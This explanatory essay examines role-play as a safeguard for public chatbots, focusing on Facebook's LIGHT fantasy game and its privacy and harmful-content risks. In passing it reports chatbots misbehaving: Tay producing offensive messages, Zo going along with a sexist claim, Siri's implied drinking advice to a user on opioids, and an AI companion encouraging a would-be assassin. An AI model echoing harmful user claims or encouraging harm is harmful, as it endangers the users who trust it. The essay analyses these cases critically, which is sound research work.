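# Role-play as a safeguard in public chatbots: personal information, harmful content and the gaps

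## Open-domain chatbots and the risks of releasing them to the public

An open-domain chatbot converses on any topic a user brings up, whereas other chatbots have one job, such as booking a flight or answering questions about a phone bill. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are open-domain, and so are the companion apps where people talk to the same invented personality for months.

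An open-domain chatbot released to the public may produce something harmful, and its users may reveal personal information that the operator then holds. Role-play is one proposed safeguard against both risks. *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) describes a chatbot that Facebook AI Research put online in a fantasy game, where player and chatbot both spoke as fictional characters. The paper argues that people who play a character should not give away who they are, and that a threat from one fictional character to another offends less than the same words from a digital assistant to its user.

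### What an operator can check before release

A chatbot with one job is fairly easy to test, because the tester can count how often it gets the job done. Open-domain chatbots are harder to test because any message has many valid replies, so nobody can write out all the correct ones for comparison, as Mehri, Choi and colleagues explain in *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022). Human judges do better than automatic scores, but they cost more and are inconsistent, since the same judge's ratings may change with mood. The workshop dealt mainly with the quality of conversation, such as whether it is engaging and coherent, but safety testing has a similar problem because testers cannot foresee everything the public will type.

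How much an operator can check in advance depends on how the chatbot produces its replies. A retrieval model scores each sentence on a fixed list for how well it fits the conversation so far, then sends the one that scores highest. The operator can therefore read the whole list beforehand and remove anything offensive. A generative model composes its reply word by word, so there is no such list to check. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10<sup>47</sup> different strings of ten words. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the rest are still far too many for anyone to review.

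Shuster and colleagues trained both kinds and, for this reason, let the public talk only to the retrieval models. Few operators would accept that restriction now, because people have come to expect generative chatbots. Developers first train a generative model on a very large body of text, which around 2020 often meant conversations from Twitter, Reddit or film subtitles. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Offensive material from the first body of text can still reappear in the model's replies.

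Even a reply from a vetted list can be wrong in context. "I agree with you!" passes any check for offensive language but is a terrible answer to a hateful remark. The example comes from *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021), a survey of what can go wrong when researchers release end-to-end ("E2E") chatbots, which learn how to reply to messages directly from conversations.

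Operators therefore add a safety classifier, a separate model that can flag harmful or offensive messages from both the user and the chatbot. When it flags one, the chatbot sends a canned reply, such as an abrupt change of subject. Dinan and colleagues report an experiment in which this arrangement worked better than several others, including cleaning the training data and blocking a list of forbidden phrases. However, classifiers can learn from their training examples to treat the names of minority groups, or African American English, as toxic in themselves.

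### Three kinds of harmful reply

Dinan and colleagues sort the harm a chatbot's replies can do into three categories, each with a nickname.

In the first, which they call the instigator effect, the system itself produces harmful content. Their example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched and then shut down in March 2016 because it produced offensive messages, including one that said feminists should burn in hell. What counts as harmful depends partly on the audience. Another chatbot read out a newspaper article announcing that Santa Claus was definitely dead, which would bother few adults but is unsuitable for a five-year-old.

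In the yea-sayer effect, a chatbot goes along with harmful content that the user supplies. The effect is also named after ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's early chatbot, which turned users' own words back into replies without understanding them. When researchers told Zo, a later chatbot from Microsoft, that women exaggerate their problems at work, it answered "Heck women:(". Such exchanges are not rare, because people are often unpleasant to chatbots. By one estimate, between 5 and 30 percent of user messages are abusive.

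The third category, the impostor effect, covers unsafe advice in situations where advice matters, such as medical questions, emergencies or a user's talk of self-harm. In one study, a participant told Siri, Apple's voice assistant, that they were taking the opioid OxyContin for back pain and going out that night, and asked how many drinks they could have. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., which the participant took to mean that drinking was fine until then. The researchers rated the potential harm as death.

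Better training data and modelling can reduce the first kind of harm, but they do less for the other two, where the system has to recognise what kind of situation it is in. Dinan and colleagues cite a chatbot trained on filtered data that gave less offensive output but still responded badly to abuse, sometimes in ways that could seem flirtatious. For medical questions, one group of researchers trained a classifier to detect requests for advice and had the chatbot give a stock response. Current models are far more capable than Siri or Zo were and would make few of these mistakes. But the categories apply however capable the model is, as does Dinan and colleagues' caution that their own safety tests can reveal errors but cannot prove that none remain.

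### What users give away

All three categories concern the chatbot's side of the conversation. Dinan and colleagues briefly discuss leaks of personal information but put them outside their scope. They mean cases where outsiders extract private details that a model has absorbed from its training data. They mention Lee-Luda, a commercial chatbot that critics accused of exposing its users' personal information.

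The privacy problem starts as soon as the user sends a message, because the operator then has it even if the chatbot never repeats any of it. The message can contain several kinds of information, and a safeguard that protects one kind may do nothing for another.

Personally identifiable information (PII) is any detail that can identify a real person, such as a name, address, phone number or account number. Software can find much of it by its format. A sensitive disclosure reveals something private, such as an illness, a sexual preference or thoughts of suicide, but need not name anyone. A PII filter would miss "I have not told my wife that I lost my job" because it contains no name or number. Sharing PII and making a sensitive disclosure are both forms of self-disclosure, which means telling another party something personal about oneself.

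Metadata is the data stored alongside a chat, such as the account, the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the location and the time. Users do not type it and mostly do not think about it, but it can reveal who they are even when they leave personal details out of their messages. If someone signs up with a work email address and then confesses to something without giving a name, the operator can connect the confession to the person.

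Dinan and colleagues noted in 2021 that users are particularly open with chatbots about their mental health, and saw this as a reason to worry about bad advice. The record of what users disclose is just as worrying. According to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026), the youth organisation Young Life surveyed adolescents and young adults in 11 countries and found that more than a third had an AI companion. Most of those who had one said it was easier to open up to it than to certain friends or family members.

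Once the operator has stored a chat, several things can happen to it:

- **Training.** The operator can use it to train the next version of the model. Shuster and colleagues did this openly, since they had built their game to study how a chatbot improves by learning from its users. Deleting the chat afterwards does not remove what the model has already learned from it.
- **Staff review.** Employees or contractors may read chats to judge the quality of replies, label examples for training or look into complaints.
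- **Publication.** Researchers may release chats as a dataset. Shuster and colleagues asked players to agree to this on entering the game, and released nothing about a player except the messages. That removes the metadata but leaves anything the player wrote, and nobody can recall a dataset once others have copied it.
- **Breach.** Intruders may steal the chats, or the operator may expose them by accident.
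- **Sale.** A company that holds chats can change hands, as the staff of Character.AI, a large service for talking to AI characters, acknowledged when the Character.AI team announced a court-supervised sale in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026).

Operators also have a reason to want intimate chats. Dinan and colleagues imagine a company that weakens its privacy protections to collect more detailed and intimate conversations, and uses them to train an artificial "close friend". Lonely users might well be better off with such a friend, but they would have given up their privacy for it, perhaps unknowingly if the company didn't tell them it was recording.

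### Two forms of role-play

In a role-play framing, the user or the model speaks as a fictional character, and it matters a good deal which one does. A nurse from Leeds might type as a blacksmith in a medieval village, or the model might reply as a pirate or a vampire instead of an assistant. A designer can choose either form without the other.

Releasing a chatbot to the public risks exposing personal information and producing harmful content, and the two kinds of character relate to different risks. Only a character for the user could plausibly hide facts about the user, since someone who talks as themselves to a fictional vampire is still using their own identity. A character for the model affects how people interpret what the model says, and perhaps also what it says.

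In Facebook's research game, the player and the model both played characters with a name and a backstory. The game took place in LIGHT, the text-based fantasy world from *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* (2019). Many commercial services fix only the model's character. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) defines an AI companion as an application that prompts users to engage with it in an emotionally meaningful way, often with a high level of personalisation, and lists "AI virtual characters" and "AI friends" among the synonyms. This definition doesn't require the user to play a character. Some users of companion services invent characters for themselves, but that is their choice and not part of the design.

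Some people use general assistants to role-play situations they expect to meet in real life, including romantic ones. A user rehearsing a break-up gives the model a part but plays themselves, and may well describe a real partner in detail to make the rehearsal realistic. This kind of role-play involves little fiction and a lot of personal information, some of it about a person who never agreed to share it.

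### How many people use AI characters and companions

Chatbot use has grown quickly. The Pew Research Center found that 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a poll from May in which 65% of US adults had used a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, in the past week. Weekly use in one survey should not exceed use of any kind in another, so the questions or the samples must differ.

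Gallup ran the widest-reaching survey on companionship, covering more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. In it, 33% said they had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had looked up information, as Gault reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of adult US internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with AI. A third of that group, or roughly 9% of adult internet users, consider the chatbot a friend. The survey asked about general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini.

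British survey figures on young people and AI companionship vary widely with what is being counted. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) comes from Ofcom, the communications regulator, and Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the breakdown. In the previous six months, 81% of those aged 11 to 17 had used a chatbot, compared with 64% of adults, but only 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had turned to one for company or for someone to talk to. Electronic Specifier's *Four in five young people in the UK* reports an Autonomy Institute study of young adults in which about 80% had used an AI companion. The difference in age can hardly explain such a large gap. Ofcom counted users who wanted company, while the Autonomy Institute counted anyone who had used a type of product, artificial personas that often have adjustable personalities and long-term memory,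 which people can try once out of curiosity without wanting company.

The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, yet nearly half of Americans aged 9 to 12 have used a chatbot or companion, including more than a third of nine-year-olds. These figures come from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), based on a nationally representative survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17.

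None of these figures shows how many users play a character themselves. A teenager who tells a companion app about a bad day at school may well tick the same box as one who plays a dragon-slayer in an adventure story they write with it.

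## The argument that playing a character protects users

Shuster and colleagues argue for role-play in a few sentences. They make one claim about what players reveal and another about how offensive the chatbot's words are, but they report no test of either.

### Players who keep to a character

The authors argue that because players are role-playing, "they should not divulge personally identifying information". They use "should" as both a prediction and a rule. They expect people playing a character, such as a blacksmith, to leave out their own details. But they also urged players to stay in character, and the game's terms explicitly prohibited sharing anything identifying. Only the prediction is an argument for role-play. Any chatbot can display a notice asking people not to give their names, so if few players gave theirs, the notice might be part of the reason.

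Spelled out, the prediction rests on a short argument:

1. The player speaks only as the character.
2. The character is a different person from the player and lives in a different world, so what is true of one is not true of the other.
3. Therefore nothing the player types describes the player.
4. Anyone who reads the record has only what the player typed.
5. Therefore no reader can work out who the player is.

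The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but they contain four assumptions, and any of them can fail without the others.

The argument that playing a character protects users assumes, among other things, that they stay in character. A player may stop to complain that the chatbot has lost track of the story, or to ask whether a human is replying, and is then typing as themselves.

The argument also depends on the character being unlike the player. Facebook's game assigned the characters, which made it hard for players to write themselves in. By contrast, Character.AI encourages users to fill in a "User Persona" field with information about themselves, including a name and background, according to Bell (2026) in *Social Chatbots and Character*. Users can invent one or more personas, but they can also enter their real details. *Character.AI and the quest for immersion in fan fiction practices*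 connects the service to the older practice of self-insert fan fiction, in which fans write themselves into the world of a favourite book or film. A fan who does this with a chatbot is taking part in a story as themselves. Even an invented character can share the player's personality or circumstances. Role-players call such characters "close to home", and Bowman (2022), in *Bleed*, an encyclopedia entry on how players and characters affect each other, notes that they leave less psychological distance between player and character.

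The fictional world also has to be remote from ours. Shuster and colleagues explain in a footnote that their players can talk about a sauce recipe from Bredwell, a place across the sea in the game, but not about the pizza in Chicago. This remoteness probably protects privacy more than anything else in the design. A medieval village has no employers, postcodes or phone numbers, so a player has few occasions to mention one. In a romance set in a present-day office, all three would fit the story.

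Finally, the argument requires that nothing outside the dialogue identify the player. The published dataset nearly meets this condition because it contains only the messages. But playing a character does not affect what an operator keeps on its own servers.

### A thief's threat and an assistant's

For example, a thief in the game might say "I'm going to steal your money" to another character. Shuster and colleagues consider this far less offensive than a digital assistant saying it directly to a human user, because the characters add "an extra level of indirection".

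The argument assumes that the offence in a remark depends on who says it, to whom, and whether the listener could take it seriously. It also assumes that both parties in the game are fictional, so neither the thief nor the person whose purse is at risk exists. An assistant, by contrast, is talking to somebody with a real bank account and may even have access to it. The same sentence should therefore offend less in the game than it would coming from an assistant.

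The argument is convincing for threats and insults between characters. It is weaker when only the model plays a character, as on many companion services. If the model plays a thief and the user is speaking as themselves, "your money" means the user's real money.

Some content is also harmful no matter which character says it. If an apothecary in the game gives a working recipe for poison, the player learns how to make it. A villain's slur may still hurt a player who belongs to the group it insults. Shuster and colleagues say only that role-play makes language "relatively less offensive", and they also protected users by vetting the chatbot's possible replies and running a safety classifier on both sides of the conversation.

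### An innkeeper from Whitby

Playing a character can hide some facts about a user and still reveal others. Suppose a woman from Whitby, an English seaside town of about 13,000 people, plays an innkeeper in a fantasy game with a chatbot. The chatbot, playing a travelling merchant, asks how she came to own the inn. She replies that she grew up in Whitby, that her brother talked their dying father into leaving him the family mill, and that she hasn't spoken to him since the burial. Later she says she has never wanted a husband because she prefers women. The mill was really a bakery, but the rest is true, and her family doesn't know she prefers women.

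Apart from the name of the town, this is good role-play. Anyone judging her acting would probably give her high marks.

A character is most useful for hiding direct identifiers. When the merchant asks for the innkeeper's name, the player can give the character's name instead of her own, and the innkeeper has no email address to give. But the player still revealed her real town, and putting a real place in a story doesn't make it fictional. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), the philosopher Fintan Mallory argues that the Baker Street of the Sherlock Holmes stories is the actual street, which is why Holmes lives near Regent's Park even if no story mentions the park.

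Whitby alone does not identify the player, but it narrows the search a great deal. Singling out one person among 8 billion takes about 33 yes-or-no questions if each answer halves the number of candidates, because 2<sup>33</sup> is slightly more than 8 billion. Knowing that the person comes from a particular town of 13,000 is equivalent to answering about 19 of them. A reader would first have to guess that the player, and not just the innkeeper, comes from Whitby, but a real Yorkshire town stands out in a medieval fantasy.

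The quarrel is a life event told as fiction. Turning the bakery into a mill gives her some protection, since a stranger cannot tell which parts of the story she made up. It protects her much less from people who know the family. Her brother would recognise the story at once, and he is the person she would least like to read it.

A story set in a world without phones keeps out phone numbers, but people in any world can have desires, fears and illnesses, so a player can give a character her own. If she gives a character her sexual preference, the role-play protects her only by leaving doubt about whether the preference is hers. That doubt offers some protection, because plenty of people enjoy playing murderers without wanting to kill anyone, but it shrinks if she returns to the same theme with every character she plays.

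Playing a character does not hide metadata. If she signed in with her usual email address, the operator could link the quarrel and the preference to her even if she had never mentioned Whitby or broken character as the innkeeper.

### Why a character may loosen the tongue

Playing a character can hide some of a user's private information, but it may also lead the user to reveal more. The best-known theory behind this worry comes from the psychologist John Suler. It concerns online disinhibition, the tendency to say things online that one would hold back face to face.

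*The Online Disinhibition Effect* (Suler, 2004) lists six factors that produce the tendency. Some plainly apply to chatbots. Users are invisible and see no frown or bored expression when they say something embarrassing, and the usual signs of status and authority are missing. The delay before a reply, which helps people be frank in emails, matters less with a chatbot that answers in seconds.

Of Suler's factors, dissociative imagination bears most directly on role-play. People may feel that their online persona and the others it meets live in a make-believe world, separate from the demands of real life. Some treat that world as a game with its own rules, which they leave behind when they switch off the computer. Suler writes that the effect is clear in fantasy games where users create an imaginary character. Facebook's researchers chose much the same setting to keep players engaged and also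 saw it as an advantage for safety, although their players received characters instead of creating them.

Suler distinguishes the effect of an imaginary self from that of anonymity. An anonymous person may try to be nobody in particular and so express a simplified self, whereas an imaginary self can become very complex. If that is right, a character someone plays for months could come to contain far more of their inner life than an anonymous question to an assistant would.

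Disinhibition can be benign, as when people share secret fears and wishes or show unusual kindness, or toxic, as when they become abusive or make threats. An operator has to plan for both, because the benign form adds sensitive disclosures to its records and the toxic form means the chatbot has to respond to more abuse. Benign disinhibition can also feel unpleasant afterwards. Suler describes people who quickly reveal personal information in an increasingly intimate email exchange, then feel exposed or ashamed.

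Theorists of role-playing games have reached a similar view. In *Bleed and Identity*, Hugaas describes "alibi", the unspoken agreement among players not to hold one another responsible for what their characters do. It lets a player say "that was not me; it was my character", and Hugaas argues that this freedom can make people less guarded about their own identity. Feelings and thoughts then cross between player and character, which role-players call bleed. The innkeeper's quarrel with her brother would be an example.

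Hugaas also suggests that players who say they never experience bleed may not notice it. That would weaken a rule against sharing personal information, which only helps people who know they are sharing it. The idea is hard to test because the evidence for bleed consists of players' own reports. It is also unclear how much alibi adds when the other party is a chatbot. A player among friends may need an excuse for what the character says, but someone alone with a program has less need for one.

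Suler (2016) says in *The Online Disinhibition Effect, 20 Years Later* that very few experimental studies demonstrate the effect, even though it is his most cited idea. It affects some people a great deal and others not at all, and people who distrust the internet may be more guarded there than in person. The theory also grew out of conversations between people rather than with chatbots. It gives good reason to suspect that a character makes people talk more freely, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much.

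Not everyone who role-plays wants to talk about their life. In *Behind the Avatar*, Williams, Moore and Kennedy (2010) combined a game's behavioural records with a survey and ethnographic work, and found that role-players used their time online as a "moratorium" for their offline lives. People who want a break from their problems have a reason to leave them out of the game. But they also found that role-players were a small and psychologically burdened group, so those who did confide might have had a lot to disclose.

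### Fictional characters that still move people

The thief example depends on the idea that a chatbot's words affect users less when they are fiction. Several philosophers agree that chatbots are fictional characters, but they do not conclude that the words have little effect.

Mallory builds on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which objects serve as props that determine what people are supposed to imagine. Children playing with a doll are supposed to imagine a baby, and people reading a chatbot's text are supposed to imagine somebody speaking. Mallory applies this to a famous story about ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum saw this as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks she was more likely playing along knowingly, and wanted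 privacy because she was typing about personal matters.

Nobody can now establish what Weizenbaum's secretary believed, and Mallory acknowledges that, unlike Weizenbaum, he was not there. But if his reading is right, she knew the therapist was made up and confided in it anyway, which counts against the idea that fiction protects privacy.

In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) use the same theory to ask who is responsible when chatbots contribute to harm. A chatbot can arouse real feelings in someone who never mistakes it for a person, just as a horror film about snakes frightens people who know there are no snakes in the room. One of their examples is Ayrin, a 28-year-old woman who set up ChatGPT to act as a boyfriend called Leo. She didn't believe Leo was real, but said his effects on her life were. She also told Leo about her life and her sexual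 fantasies, which became material for the story they made together.

A chatbot accepts whatever the user types and builds on it, whereas a novel takes no input from its reader and a video game limits what a player can add. The chatbot is also available all day, in a window like the one people use to message their friends, and has no chapter endings or loading screens to mark where the story stops. Voinea and colleagues call this "leaky" fiction and suspect that companies design it that way for commercial reasons.

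The philosopher Tom Roberts similarly describes these fictions as "interactive, co-constructed, and self-involving" in an abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*. Self-involvement matters for privacy because a story that involves the user is likely to need facts about the user. Roberts's university, the University of Exeter, says in *"Fictional" chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* that seeing chatbots as fictional characters helps to explain why people confide in them.

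A character's words can also have consequences outside the story. Voinea and colleagues cite a man who set out to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II with the encouragement of his AI companion. Character.AI warns users that "everything Characters say is made up". This warning corrects a false belief, but according to the make-believe account, users can be deeply affected without holding any false belief. Friend and Goffin (2025), in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, accept that the comparison with fiction is illuminating but deny that it resolves the ethical concerns, including emotional dependency and exploitation.

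These cases are strongest as evidence against designs in which only the model has a character, because Ayrin and Weizenbaum's secretary both spoke as themselves. The cases are weaker evidence about a brief encounter between a thief and an innkeeper in a medieval village, where the player has a character too.

### Talk that identifies nobody

A defender of role-play can accept that characters make people more open but argue that this need not put their privacy at risk. What a player confesses as an innkeeper does her no harm if nobody can find out who she is. Suler's theory gives this argument some support, since one reason people open up online is that nobody can directly link what they say to the rest of their lives. This openness can also be good for them. Bowman notes that drama therapists use the distance between a client and a role to let the client feel strong emotions and still reflect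 on them. The player from Whitby may have benefited from telling the merchant about her brother.

The reply depends on how anonymous the player is. *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition* distinguishes being nameless from the much broader condition of being unidentifiable. Using a character's name makes a player nameless, but she is unidentifiable only if nothing else in her story or the operator's records reveals who she is.

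The reply is fairly strong for strangers reading a published dataset that contains only messages, provided that players leave out details like Whitby. It is much weaker for the operator. Suler wrote in 2004 that, for the most part, others online know only what a person tells them. That was a fair description of other people in a chat room, but the company running a service also has its connection records and, usually, an account. In a private conversation with a chatbot, only that company receives the confession, and it may already know who is making it.

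## The LIGHT game: a public chatbot built around role-play

Facebook's researchers set their game in LIGHT (Learning in Interactive Games with Humans and Text), a medieval fantasy world made entirely of written descriptions. Crowdworkers, who are paid for small online tasks, wrote almost all of it, including 663 places, 3,462 objects and 1,755 characters. As *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game* explains, each character has a persona, a profile of three to five sentences for whoever plays it. The gravedigger, for example, is badly paid and lonely, and wants a living person to talk to.

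Pairs of crowdworkers then played these characters and produced 10,777 dialogues, which later helped train the chatbot. In one, a king gives his servant a sceptre to polish, and the servant says, "I have not seen my family in ages." The crowdworker took this from the servant's persona, though out of context it looks like a sensitive disclosure. An assigned persona can protect a player in a way that an assigned name cannot, because it supplies answers to personal questions.

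### One mini-game

In the public version, one human player talked to one chatbot in conversations that Shuster and colleagues call mini-games. The game assigned both characters, placed them in a LIGHT location and showed the player a description of it. The player only had to speak in character and had no quest to complete.

After six messages from each side, the player could take the same character to a new place, stay and wait for someone new to arrive, switch to a new pair of characters in a new setting, or stop. An earlier version offered only one of the three ways to continue. When the researchers added the other two, the share of players who continued rose by about 3 percentage points.

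An automated "dungeon master", named after the person who runs a fantasy role-playing game, awarded players stars for the acting in each message. The stars counted towards a leaderboard, and a player who earned 11 in one mini-game also got a badge, or two badges for 16. Each badge represented a character, so collecting the full set meant playing many different roles.

### What the acting score rewards

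The dungeon master was a retrieval model, but it judged the player's message instead of picking a reply from a list:

1. The model took in the player's persona, the setting and the conversation so far.
2. It scored every message in its training set for how well it would fit as the player's next line, and scored the player's real message in the same way.
3. The rank of the player's message among all of these determined the stars. A place in the top 100 earned four stars, the top 1,000 three and the top 2,000 two.

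Any other message got one star. The paper also mentions a maximum of five stars, but gives no threshold for a fifth.

The training messages came from people playing LIGHT characters, so the model learned roughly what a blacksmith or a thief says. A blacksmith's message about horseshoes should rank above one about a job in a phone shop. Players agreed to the terms once, when they entered the game, but the score gave them a reason to stay in character in every message.

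However, the score measures how well a message fits the scene, not whether it is private. The woman from Whitby who gave her innkeeper her own family quarrel would probably have earned many stars for it. A high score may also have been easy to get. If the model compared each message with the roughly 111,000 that crowdworkers had written for training, reaching the top 2,000 meant reaching about the top 2%. But nearly all the competing messages came from other conversations and would have made little sense as a reply, so a player could do quite well just by answering the question.

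A low score had no further consequences. About 84% of the dialogues earned more than six stars, the total for one star per message, and 4% earned fewer because the player left early. The remaining 12% earned exactly six, and most of these players seem to have received the minimum for every message. Some may have ignored their characters, but the researchers acknowledge that the score was noisy, so the model may have given low scores to others who acted well.

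### The other protections

The researchers didn't rely on role-play alone. They also used the following protections.

| Protection | Risk | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Terms that forbid identifying details | Personal information | Tells players the rule when they enter, and relies on them to follow it |
| Release of messages only | Personal information | Keeps all other data about players out of the public dataset, but leaves in whatever they typed |
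| Safety classifier on both sides | Harmful content | Flags offensive messages from the player or the chatbot |
| Retrieval models with vetted replies | Harmful content | Lets researchers remove offensive sentences before any player sees them |
| Vetted places and characters | Harmful content | Keeps offensive language out of the descriptions and personas |
| Data from earlier work on gender bias in LIGHT | Harmful content | Addresses bias in the crowdworkers' dialogues |

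The researchers checked the chatbot's replies for offensive language, but that check may have missed a privacy problem. They trained their models in three rounds and added players' messages to the training data after each of the first two. The paper doesn't specify whether they also added those messages to the list of possible replies. If they did, the chatbot could have sent one player's sentence word for word to another, and the check would not have removed personal details such as "I live behind the station in Leeds".

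### Who played, and for how long

The researchers recruited unpaid players through online advertisements. When they froze the data for release, 13,188 people had played. The training set contains 41,131 dialogues with 230,992 human messages, set in 587 places and featuring 630 characters.

This comes to about three dialogues per player, or a total of 17 or 18 messages of about 12 words each. Some people must have played much more, but the typical player wrote a couple of hundred words in all and met a new character in each mini-game. Users of companion services may talk to the same character for months, so the game is weak evidence about what people reveal once they feel they know a character.

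Shuster and colleagues assigned models to mini-games at random and compared their "continue rate", the share of players who went on to another mini-game. It ranged from 68% to 75% across models. The rate was 1.3 percentage points higher for models that had also trained on players' messages. To the researchers' surprise, players preferred the smaller of two models. The larger one made fewer mistakes, but testers more often found it repetitive or boring.

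The continue rate measures how much people enjoyed the game, not how safe it was. It doesn't distinguish players who left because of an offensive reply from those who left for unrelated reasons, and players who kept playing may have been sharing personal information with the chatbot.

### When the player or the model slips

The paper does not report how many messages contained personal details or how many were harmful. It does compare the words in the game's dialogues with those in the crowdworkers' dialogues, which gives some idea of how players behaved.

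Players used far more modern slang than the crowdworkers did. They wrote "ur" 93 times as often, "u" 28 times as often and "dude" six times as often, and some used emojis. Players can use slang while talking about the fantasy world, so it is not evidence that they disclosed personal information. It does show that they kept some of their own writing habits, which might hint at their age. The multiples also make the difference look more dramatic than it is. Crowdworkers had to pass a test and were writing for pay, so they presumably hardly ever wrote "ur", and even modest use by players would produce a large multiple.

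The dialogues were also more violent and more affectionate. "Stab" was 8.5 times as common, "dagger" 6.1 times and "kills" 4.9 times, while "smiles" was 12.9 times as common and "kiss" 6.1 times. Words about farming became rarer. The researchers plausibly conclude that players wanted more excitement than crowdworkers did. But word counts can't show whether anyone was hurt or offended, since "stab" may refer to a goblin and "kiss" to a knight kissing a queen's hand. This vocabulary also makes it harder to filter for safety, because a strict classifier would interrupt ordinary sword fights and a lenient one might miss real abuse phrased in medieval language.

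The chatbot had trouble staying in character too. Crowdworkers who talked with two of the models and checked each reply for mistakes flagged mistaken identity or location, such as speaking as the wrong character, in 9.1% of the smaller model's messages and 5.3% of the larger one's. If such mistakes were independent, a mini-game with six replies would have about a 44% chance of containing at least one with the smaller model and 28% with the larger. In one of the paper's screenshots, a line labelled "mountain lion" is about being a servant and doing squats and bench presses.

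These mistakes matter because the argument about offensive language assumes that the player hears a character speaking. A threat from a thief is part of the story, but a threat from a character who was a priest a moment ago is harder to interpret. Players complained about these mistakes, though they could have been worse, because a model that draws its replies from LIGHT dialogues will usually sound like some inhabitant of LIGHT, even if it is the wrong one. Generative models can leave the fiction in more ways, which later researchers have tested.

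### Why nobody can tell what role-play contributed

If someone read all 230,992 messages and found hardly any personal details, playing a character would be only one possible explanation. The terms also forbade such details, players had few occasions to mention them in a medieval setting, and each conversation ended after six messages. The players may also have differed from other chatbot users, since they had clicked on an advertisement for a fantasy game.

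Likewise, the vetted list could explain a low rate of harmful replies, since it would have kept the chatbot fairly inoffensive as a digital assistant too. Role-play itself might make players take less offence at a given sentence, but the researchers did not ask them about this.

To measure the effect of role-play, the researchers would have needed a second group of players who talked to the same models without playing a character, under the same terms and with the same classifier. They could then have counted personal details in both groups and asked players how offensive they found the same replies. They already assigned models to mini-games at random, so much of the setup was in place. But they built the game to test whether a chatbot could learn from its players, and their finding that it could did not depend on whether the players were safe.

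### The released messages

Anyone can download the players' dialogues by following the instructions on the project's web page, ParlAI's *LIGHT*. The live game seems to have closed. The page for its code, Facebook Research's *LIGHT*, describes the game in the past tense, and the company archived that page in October 2023.

Nobody appears to have published an audit of the LIGHT dialogues for personal details. The paper describes the terms and the removal of other player data, but it doesn't mention searching the messages themselves. Other chat records have been audited. *Trust No Bot* (2024) examined personal disclosures in WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. WildChat's creators had used software to remove names and email addresses, but *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that sensitive data remained and that the creators removed more after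 researchers told them.

An audit of LIGHT would be feasible, since the players wrote fewer than 3 million words. Names and phone numbers would be fairly easy to find, but sensitive disclosures would be harder to identify, because a player who writes as a servant missing their family may only be following the assigned persona. An auditor could compare each personal statement with the persona and look more closely at those that the player added. Even then, only the player would know which of the added statements were true.

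### Paid workers with assigned personas

Researchers had asked people to speak as assigned characters before, but usually paid workers rather than the public. LIGHT's creators modelled its personas on PersonaChat, a dataset of conversations between pairs of crowdworkers who each played a character from a five-sentence profile. *When Crowd Meets Persona* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes PersonaChat and its successor, Multi-Session Chat, in which crowdworkers resumed a conversation after a break of seven hours to seven days. Wei, Shuster and colleagues used LIGHT itself to collect group conversations between assigned characters for *Multi-Party Chat*.

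These datasets show that people can hold a conversation as somebody else. They are poor evidence of what the public would do, because crowdworkers are given instructions and could lose their payment if they ignore them. LIGHT's players and crowdworkers differed markedly in their use of slang, for example.

Cho and colleagues wrote a new Korean dataset partly because real conversations contain people's personal details. They hired 11 actors, who each invented a persona, such as Hungry Sloth, a good-natured night owl who loves fantasy novels. Crowdworkers then chose an actor and started a chat. Neither side was allowed to share personal information or ask who the other person was, and a moderator could watch the chats and penalise offensive workers.

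Interviews with four of the actors cast doubt on the idea that a character is a different person from its player. Three of them put the similarity between their persona and their real self at roughly 50 to 60 percent. For one actor, the similarity had grown during the project. When a chat partner asked whether this actor had been for a walk that day, the actor went for one to avoid deceiving the partner. The moderator preferred some similarity because actors whose personas were very unlike them were harder to communicate with. However, the actors had chosen their own personas, so assigned characters like LIGHT's may differ more from their players.

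Only the actors had personas. The crowdworkers they talked to spoke more or less as themselves, as many users of companion services do. Despite the rules, some were rude, and some treated the actor as an AI. One crowdworker told an actor about being lonely and facing the holidays alone. This was sensitive information to share with someone playing a character, but it broke no rule against identifying details. The four interviews are too few to establish how common such moments were.

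### BlenderBot 3, a public release without a game

In August 2022 the same research group, by then part of Meta AI, released a public chatbot whose users did not play characters. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a generative model that could search the internet and talk about the real world with any adult in the United States.

BlenderBot 3 also had a long-term memory. If a user mentioned that their cat was black, the model could write a note about the cat and use it later. Users could read this memory. Unlike LIGHT, which gave players facts about somebody else to talk about, BlenderBot 3 collected facts about its users.

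The researchers also included the LIGHT players' dialogues in BlenderBot 3's training data. Anything a player revealed in the game could therefore have gone into a second public chatbot, whose replies, unlike those in LIGHT, nobody could vet in advance.

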